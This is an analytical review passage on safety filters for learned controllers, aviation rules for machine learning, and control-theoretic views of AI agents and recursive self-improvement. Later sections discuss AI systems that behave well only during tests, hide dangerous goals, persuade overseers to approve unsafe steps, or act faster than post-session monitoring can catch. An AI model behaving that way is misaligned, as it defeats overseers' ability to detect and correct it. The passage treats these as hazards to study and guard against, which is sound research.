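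Protecting several vehicles that share a junction is harder. *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026) tested different filters around unsafe policies at a roundabout and an intersection. Only filters with a backup manoeuvre prevented every collision, both on the training map and on a new one. Filters that applied published barrier functions one step at a time did not. Throughput rose from 0.87 to between 1.18 and 1.21 vehicles per second because more vehicles reached their exits. A filter can therefore improve performance when the policy is bad enough, but these results provide little evidence of how much it would reduce the performance of a good policy.

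The safety filter itself can be learned. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) describes a test in which a human driver tried to race a real car around an oval track. The learned filter slowed the car before the bends, mostly followed the driver's inputs on the straights, and kept the car within the road edges. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports no violations with a learned filter on a simple plant, even when there was too much noise for a conventional predictive filter to find a feasible plan. Both results are encouraging, but neither guarantees safety under other conditions.

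*Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how a safety filter's model can fail after the policy changes. The filter used a model learned from data, with a margin to allow for the model's errors. The margin was fixed and came from data recorded under a different policy. The errors stayed within it on 0.3% to 95% of steps, depending on which trained policy was in control. Training had therefore caused a distribution shift for the filter as well as for the controller.

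The same paper corrects its earlier versions, which had reported no violations for a simulated pole on a cart. A corrected evaluation with the earlier learner found violations on about 14% of steps. On a simulated drone, the newer method prevented every violation of the limits the filter covered, but the drone broke other limits, which had no barrier function, on 12.6% of steps. A report of "zero violations" should therefore list the limits it covers.

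### Chattering at the boundary

Suppose a learned driver always accelerates at 2 m/s², and a monitor brakes at 5 m/s² whenever the speed is above 20 m/s. If the monitor checks the speed every 0.1 seconds, the readings are 20.0, 20.2, 19.7, 19.9, 20.1, 19.6 and so on, and the brakes come on almost three times a second. The car stays close to the limit, but this constant switching, called chattering, wears out the brakes. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) attributes abrupt intervention to the on-or-off logic of most existing filters.

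A barrier function makes the car approach the limit more gradually. With h = 20 − v and α = 2, the highest allowed acceleration falls from 2 m/s² at 19 m/s to zero at 20 m/s. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) brings this gradual action to filters that normally intervene only at the edge of a safe set. A single parameter sets how strongly the filter acts. The paper also offers a faster, learned approximation, but its guarantee applies only to the exact calculation.

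Chattering can stop a machine from completing its task. In *A Safe and Efficient Control Strategy for a Weakly Instrumented Wheeled Loader* (2026), a filter that corrected only the next command began chattering in front of the first obstacle after 27 seconds, and the loader never got past it. This filter changed the proposed speed by 1.3 m/s on average, compared with 0.01 and 0.02 m/s for two predictive filters that also penalised rapid changes in the commands. The predictive filters corrected the steering more, as one would expect when a machine drives around an obstacle instead of stopping in front of it. Their speed commands changed about 9 to 15 times more slowly.

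Sensor noise can cause chattering even with a barrier function, and smoothing the measurements adds delay. *The Space-Time Transform* (2026) tests several solutions on a vehicle that has to brake before a boundary:

| Filter | Runs that stayed safe |
|---|---|
| standard barrier function, raw measurements | 64% |
| added safety distance | 100% |
| measurements smoothed before they reach the filter | 0% |
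| smoothing built into the barrier condition, little delay | 100% |
| smoothing built into the barrier condition, more delay | 92% |

The added distance prevented violations but did not stop the chattering, and the fourth design reduced the chattering by more than 99%. Smoothing the measurements beforehand removed the command from the inequality, the same problem that choosing h = d caused in the wall example, and the vehicle went an average of 176 metres past the boundary.

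Online adaptation raises a further problem, because the filter needs a model of a plant whose parameters are unknown. *An Error-Based Safety Buffer for Safe Adaptive Control* (2025) instead filters the reference model, whose equations the designer knows, and adds a buffer for the tracking error. This avoided the chattering of the paper's second method, which filters the command to the plant but works for a wider range of problems.

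### Deadlock and filters that leave no room

A filter can also make a loop settle in the wrong place. For example, a robot might always move straight towards its goal, which lies behind a long, flat wall. The filter removes the part of each command that points into the wall, and the rest moves the robot sideways until it is directly opposite the goal. There the whole command points into the wall, so the filter removes all of it and the robot stops. If someone pushes the robot sideways, it returns to the same spot. The loop is stable and safe, but the robot never reaches its goal.

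In *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) warn that a filter can create unwanted resting points, limit cycles and trajectories that grow without bound, even if the original controller stabilises the plant. They propose tuning the controller and filter together, which removed stable unwanted resting points in simulated obstacle-avoidance tasks without making the robot unsafe. The method covers linear plants with linear controllers, so it does not directly apply to a neural policy.

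A safety filter that accounts for future corrections can intervene less overall. A standard barrier filter makes the smallest correction at each moment, even if a slightly larger one now would avoid a much larger one later. *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) adds a learned estimate of future corrections to the filter. In one collision-avoidance environment, this cut total intervention by about 50% across 100 starting conditions.

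Some restrictions are so tight that the learned component has no effect. With α = 0.1, the filter in the wall example already restricts a car travelling at 20 m/s when it is 240 metres from the wall. On a 200-metre road, the filter would therefore determine how hard the car brakes whenever it reached that speed, and a trial there would mostly test the filter.

### Training with the filter in place

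If engineers add a filter only after training, the policy may keep outputting commands that the filter has to change. They can avoid this by training with the filter on, but then the policy may come to depend on it. *CBF-RL* (2025) compares policies trained in several ways in more than 1,000 random test environments. A policy trained only with the filter performed well with the filter on and much worse without it. Adding a safety term to the training reward produced a policy that could reach its goal with the filter off, though without the filter's guarantee.

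Many reinforcement-learning methods use a second network, called a critic, to estimate how good each command is. If a filter replaces a command during training and the critic learns only from the replacement, the critic gets no data on the original command. As *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* points out, the policy then optimises its commands using untrained estimates.

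### What aviation certifiers accept

Aviation regulators grade each part of an aircraft by the harm its failure could cause, from level A (catastrophic) to level E (no effect on safety). A controller whose error could crash an airliner falls under level A.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) excludes learned components from the top two levels, A and B, for now. In the second issue of its machine-learning guidance, from March 2024, EASA initially accepts components trained on labelled examples only at level C or below, and those trained on unlabelled data only at level D or below. The guidance also forbids lowering the assurance level of items within a machine-learning component, so adding a backup controller would probably not be enough to make a network acceptable in a level A function. The guidance is not binding, but EASA was already applying its earlier guidance to individual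 projects through special conditions, according to its May 2023 roadmap.

Testing alone cannot meet EASA's requirements. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) explains that applicants must show that a network is stable and robust across its whole intended range of use, which no finite set of tests can establish. Formal verification can help, as with the offline certificates described earlier. Researchers have used the Reluplex verifier to prove ten properties of early networks for ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system.

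EASA's first guidance, from 2021, covered only frozen components, which EASA's Guillaume Soudain described as "not continuously learning in operations" in Aviation Week's *Certifying Artificial Intelligence Is Key To Automating Air Mobility*. The 2024 issue also excluded reinforcement learning, even for policies that engineers freeze before use, such as those tested on the tokamaks. According to EASA (2026), its first proposed rules came out on 10 November 2025 and a draft third issue of the guidance on 3 June 2026. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposed rules leave reinforcement learning for later. The draft guidance does cover it, along with advanced automation, but EASA's announcement of the draft (2026) does not mention learning during operation.

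Neither text is final. Comments on the draft guidance closed on 12 August 2026. Comments on the proposed rules closed in March, and Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported on 10 September that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal, applying the general rules to particular parts of aviation, was still to come.

In its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (July 2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) distinguishes "learned AI", which is frozen, from "learning AI", which changes in use. The FAA expects existing regulations to be adequate for learned AI, although engineers still need new methods to show compliance. Each updated version of learned AI has to go through safety assurance again. That would be impractical for a controller that changes every few seconds, so the FAA wants assurance for learning AI to cover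 the learning process. It describes learning AI systems as "ongoing research topics" and suggests they may need new regulations, possibly with repeated certification. For AI in general, it recommends starting with functions whose failure would have minor effects.

The main technical standard is also unfinished. The standards bodies SAE International, in the United States, and EUROCAE, in Europe, are writing it together as ARP6983 and ED-324. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft from 1 August 2025, and slides by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) from the same month gave June 2026 as the publication target. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026. A separate analysis of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning is due on 30 June 2027.

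## Arguments that apply control theory to AI systems in general

Several researchers have applied control theory to language-model agents, which carry out tasks by choosing their own steps and tools, and to the process by which one generation of AI helps to build the next. Nobody has equations for either, even incomplete ones like those engineers can usually write for a car or an aircraft.

### A stability budget for AI agents

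Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, sort agents by what they may change while they control a plant.

| Level | What the agent may change | Resulting loop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing | fixed |
| 2 | its memory and the controller's parameters | time-varying |
| 3 | which controller or tool to use | switching |
| 4 | how estimators, planners and controllers connect | switching between structures |
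| 5 | the goals and the design itself | goals and plant evolve together |

Reasoning and tool calls also add delay. The levels are only a classification. A level 2 agent that learns too fast can destabilise a loop that a slow level 5 agent would leave stable.

The theorems start from a Lyapunov function V for each controller the agent can choose. They assume that V falls at a rate of at least γ while the parameters stay constant, so every frozen version of the loop already settles. Learning and delay make V fall more slowly, and each switch can multiply it by up to ν. The loop still settles if

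γ > L_θ ρ + L_d η + β τ + (ln ν)/T.

Here ρ is the speed at which the parameters change, η is the speed at which the goals and design change, τ is the total delay and T is the average time between switches. L_θ, L_d and β measure how strongly V responds to each. The condition for a level 4 agent has another term like the last one, for changes of structure. Eslami and Yu call this condition a stability budget, because an agent that learns faster has to switch less often or respond sooner.

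They tested it on a simulated plant with two state variables and two controllers, without a language model.

| Part of the budget | Cautious run | Hasty run |
|---|---|---|
| available (γ) | 0.609 | 0.609 |
| used by learning | 0.120 | 2.800 |
| used by delay | 0.075 | 0.500 |
| used by switching | 0.197 | 1.971 |
| remaining | 0.217 | −4.662 |

The cautious run settled and the hasty one diverged. With these constants, a delay of 0.24 seconds would use the whole budget, so an agent that took a second to answer would have no guarantee.

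The test supports the argument less than it appears to. Eslami and Yu treat a negative remainder as a prediction of divergence, but it means only that the theorem gives no guarantee. Their γ is also too high, because they calculated it without the delayed part of the plant's equations. When that part is included with almost no delay, γ can be at most about 0.20. The cautious run's remainder is then negative too, so the theorem does not explain why that run settled.

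The theorem for the full budget also needs correcting, because it requires V to grow with the size of the parameters but fall towards zero while they stay constant. This is impossible unless the parameters are all zero. The paper's simpler theorem, which covers only learning and switching, avoids the problem because its V depends only on the plant's state. Making V depend only on the plant's state and the agent's memory would fix the full-budget theorem.

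The practical advice is sounder. An agent can avoid rapid switching by changing controllers only when the evidence clearly favors the other one. Suppose it switches when a score rises above 0.5 and switches back when the score falls below −0.5. If the score changes by at most 0.5 per second, switches are at least two seconds apart.

The constants are unknown for a real language model, and Eslami and Yu acknowledge that bounding them may be hard. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey, treats the model's error as a bounded disturbance, as in input-to-state stability, and occasional calls to the model as irregular sampling. But a language model's error depends on the plant data it receives, so a bound that holds under ordinary conditions may fail under abnormal ones.

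### Whether to restrict closed-loop AI

In *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI*, Worley argues that AI is more dangerous if it can adjust itself using the results of its own actions. An AI without that ability needs someone else to improve it, which gives a person the chance to decide whether the change is good. Worley proposes a moratorium on autonomous systems without a human in the loop, especially AI that improves itself or trains other AI. He guesses that this might make the world 20% safer, but gives no calculation.

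The essay also lists objections to its own proposal. No physical system is completely open-loop, and two open-loop systems can form a closed loop together. A language model with frozen weights can still change its behaviour in response to its earlier output. The usual definition of closed-loop is also far too broad for a law, because it covers cruise control. One commenter suggests calling an AI closed-loop only if an evaluation of its performance feeds back into it. That would exclude a chatbot that only rereads its own text, but include a coding agent that runs tests and revises its program, along with many useful industrial controllers.

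Another commenter illustrates the danger with a hypothetical chatbot that checks new training data against facts it has already accepted and discards whatever conflicts with them. If it accepts one false fact, it will discard the evidence that could correct it.

Control theory supports part of the proposal. Online adaptation can fail through parameter drift. A frozen controller avoids this drift, and a review between updates could catch it. But removing feedback altogether would make an unstable plant impossible to control. A workable restriction would have to specify which parts of a system may change, how fast, and who checks the result.

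### Correcting successive AI systems

The opposite argument is that feedback could make recursive self-improvement safer. In this process, each AI system designs a better one. If each generation enlarges small errors in its predecessor's goals, giving the first system almost the right goals is not enough. But developers could test and correct each new system before letting it build a successor.

The example plant from the theory sections shows what this requires. Let x be a system's deviation from its intended goals. Suppose that x grows by 20% per generation without correction, and that developers try to remove 0.7 times the deviation they measure.

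| Correction | What happens to x |
|---|---|
| none | grows by 20% a generation |
| tests detect the whole deviation | halves each generation |
| tests detect a quarter of it | grows by 2.5% a generation |
| corrections come two generations late | oscillates, growing by about 6% a generation |

The developers need tests that detect enough of the deviation soon enough, but they do not need perfect goals at the start or an exact model of how goals change. If every test reads 0.1 too low, x settles at 0.14 instead of zero.

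Critics object that nobody can yet define x, let alone measure it. Developers can read every weight in a network, which is more access than most engineers have to a plant, but they cannot tell from the weights what goals the system has. If they could measure its goals reliably, they could train directly on that measurement, and control theory would add little. A system that behaves well only during tests would give a reading of zero whatever its goals were.

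The relevant properties may also change suddenly. A system might show no sign of a dangerous goal until it is capable enough to act on it. If corrections cannot exceed 1 per generation, a limit like the actuator's in the theory sections, a jump in x from 4 to 6 puts the system beyond recovery. Fifty generations of small, successful corrections would not show whether the next change will be that large.

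Delay should be easier to deal with, because developers can pause after each generation until the tests are complete. But Conitzer (2026) warns in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that the speed of the process or the complexity of the decisions may make it hard to keep people involved. They might keep approving steps they no longer understand because the AI argues that the steps are safe. Handing all of the correction to another AI does not solve this, because people would still have to get that AI right, and building it would be the last alignment work they did.

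Conitzer also describes a working group at an October 2026 event that tried to list the conditions under which recursive self-improvement would be acceptable. The suggestions ranged from better cybersecurity to ensuring that the AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer thinks the members were imagining different outcomes. One group's discussion is anecdotal evidence that the field is far from agreeing on a target. The open problems listed in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) likewise include finding criteria for when repeated self-modification converges.

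### When AI research speeds itself up

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models the pace of AI development, leaving goals aside. Better AI makes research more productive, but the remaining problems get harder. The model compares the two effects in one number:

R = χa/σ.

Here, a is how much an improvement in AI raises later research productivity, χ is the fraction of that gain that remains after testing and other bottlenecks, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. The effect of a small improvement grows over successive development cycles if R is above 1 and fades if R is below 1.

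In Burtsev's model, unlike in most of the loops described earlier, delay cannot cause instability. The feedback only adds to progress, so delay affects only how fast an improvement's effect grows, not whether it grows. With R = 1.5 and a six-month cycle, the effect can grow at most 2.25-fold a year, even if unlimited computing power speeds up everything except the cycle.

Sharing discoveries can push an industry past the threshold. Suppose two laboratories each have an R of 0.7 from their own improvements and gain 0.4 from each other's. Neither would pass the threshold alone, but together they have an R of 1.1.

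Burtsev proves the threshold for the model's equations and presents the simulated scenarios as demonstrations, not forecasts. More computing power or more researchers can speed up progress without changing R, so fast progress is not evidence that R is above 1. R also does not measure safety, though it affects how much time developers have to make corrections.

### Formal stability analysis for AI

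In *Out of Control*, Perrier (2025) argues that formal control theory should be central to alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Perrier divides an AI system into ten layers, from hardware through training and behaviour up to society, so that researchers can specify where each safeguard acts and how it affects the others. For example, poor training data can undermine a filter on the system's output.

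A worked example connects two of the layers. Training changes a model's weights, with some random noise, and a safety score is a weighted sum of the weights plus more noise. A standard method then estimates the weights from the score and corrects them in the way that minimizes an expected penalty. This works for a single weight, but with two weights and a score of w₁ + w₂, the pairs (1, 1) and (100, −98) both score 2. The training noise makes the uncertainty about the individual weights grow without limit, so the steady-state solution that Perrier uses does not exist. Developers can read the weights directly anyway, but they lack a reliable equation linking the weights to safety.

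Perrier expects the objection that large models are too complex for this kind of analysis, and points out that robust and stochastic control were designed for uncertain systems. But robust control needs a bound on the uncertainty, and nobody has established one for large language models. Perrier also suggests designing for the worst case to prevent an AI from exploiting a badly chosen score. This helps only if the cases the designer considers include the exploit.

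Some machine-learning researchers call a model stable if it keeps working when the data distribution changes, whereas control theorists use the word for how a system moves over time. To address this, Ullrich and colleagues propose separate definitions. They call a system robust if its input–output relationship stays the same across a specified range of conditions, such as sensor noise, and sensitive if it changes by a specified amount when it should. For example, a driving system should respond if a child on the pavement turns towards the road.

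Ullrich and colleagues' definition of stability covers systems with internal memory. It measures how much the input–output relationship changes at each step, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The system counts as stable if these changes never grow between disturbances. They treat the divergence as a Lyapunov function, but it measures the size of the latest step, not the distance from an operating point. A system whose average output rises by 0.1 at every step therefore counts as stable, because the changes never grow, even though its output increases without limit.

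Comparing each version with a fixed reference would reveal this drift. *SAHOO* (2026), a method for monitoring self-improving models, measures how far each new version has moved from the initial model. But this comparison can also count a wanted improvement as drift.

None of these definitions replaces an analysis of the whole loop. The team's stability definition does not cover a frozen network without memory, but the frozen correction with θ = 1.6 in the theory sections made its loop diverge.

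### Hazard analysis without equations

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) uses the structure of a control loop without needing its equations. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) explains its four steps. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. Next they draw a diagram showing who or what controls each process and what feedback the controller gets. They then identify unsafe control actions and work out how each could happen.

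A control action, such as the command to stop an AI agent, can be unsafe in four ways. An operator might fail to send the command when it is needed, or send it when it is unnecessary and leave a server half repaired. The operator might also send it too late, or lift the stop before anyone has found the fault. The method can identify a hazard even if every part works as designed, as the X-15's gain rule did.

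Barrett and colleagues list ways in which people could lose control of a system that contains AI. The AI may act faster than its human controllers can respond, and the feedback they receive may be late or incomplete. People may also underestimate what the AI can do, or depend on it too heavily to switch it off. Safeguards can weaken after a long period without accidents, because people conclude that the safeguards were unnecessary. The study covers one simple type of control loop and leaves out self-improving AI and groups of agents.

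Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, combined STPA with two related methods to study a hypothetical AI company whose coding agent can change the company's own software. They reconstructed its safeguards from documents published by real developers and from regulations. The documents described four kinds of control action, including pausing or restricting an AI system, without naming who carries them out. The documents also named someone who could expand an AI's deployment, but no one who could reduce it. The companies may have filled these gaps internally without publishing the details.

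According to the STPA part of the study, a stop command could arrive too late because an alert was waiting in a queue or the decision procedure was slow. The documents also describe monitoring that reviews an agent's work after a session ends. With the 30-minute monitoring delay mentioned in the study, an agent that needed ten minutes to make a harmful change would finish before anyone could respond.

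Safeguards could also weaken through ordinary use. The agent's code becomes part of the codebase it reads before its next task, and its tests become the standard for judging later code. A consistent mistake could therefore become part of the checks meant to catch it, a problem related to performative prediction. Switching to a new model could also suddenly make monitoring designed for the old one inadequate.

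Carlucci and colleagues did not observe any of this in a real company or estimate how likely it is. Other analysts might draw the control structure differently. The method is still useful now, because checking whether someone has the authority to stop an agent does not require an equation that describes the agent.

### Measurements that would make the theorems apply

The results on switching, delay and growth are theorems about equations, except that the full stability budget needs a repair. Applying them to language models or to successive AI systems is still an analogy. STPA involves no such mathematical claim, so testing its findings means checking whether the hazards exist in real organisations.

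Developers could test the analogy for successive systems by giving a small model a measurable flaw, such as a tendency to overstate its confidence. They would use the flawed model to help train one successor and an unaltered model to help train another in the same way. If the flaw raises overconfidence by 10 percentage points in the first model and by 5 in its successor, the factor for that generation is 0.5. Repeating the experiment with larger flaws and more capable models would show whether the factor stays constant or jumps.

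The tests also need checking. One team could plant flaws without telling the team that looks for them, then record what fraction the second team finds and how long it takes. Carlucci and colleagues recommend that companies track the time from alert to intervention, the share of agent activity they monitor, and the amount of AI-written code per human reviewer. Timed drills could show whether a stop command arrives before a planted fault causes simulated damage.

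For Burtsev's model, a laboratory could give randomly chosen research teams a better AI assistant and measure how much more those teams improve the next assistant. It would also need to estimate how quickly research is getting harder, which is difficult because the assistants and the problems change at the same time.

A stability guarantee needs a limit that holds in every state the loop can reach, including states that no earlier AI system has been capable enough to produce. Such experiments give only an average. A factor of 0.5 across ten generations of small models would be encouraging, but it would not establish that limit for an eleventh model that could detect the test.
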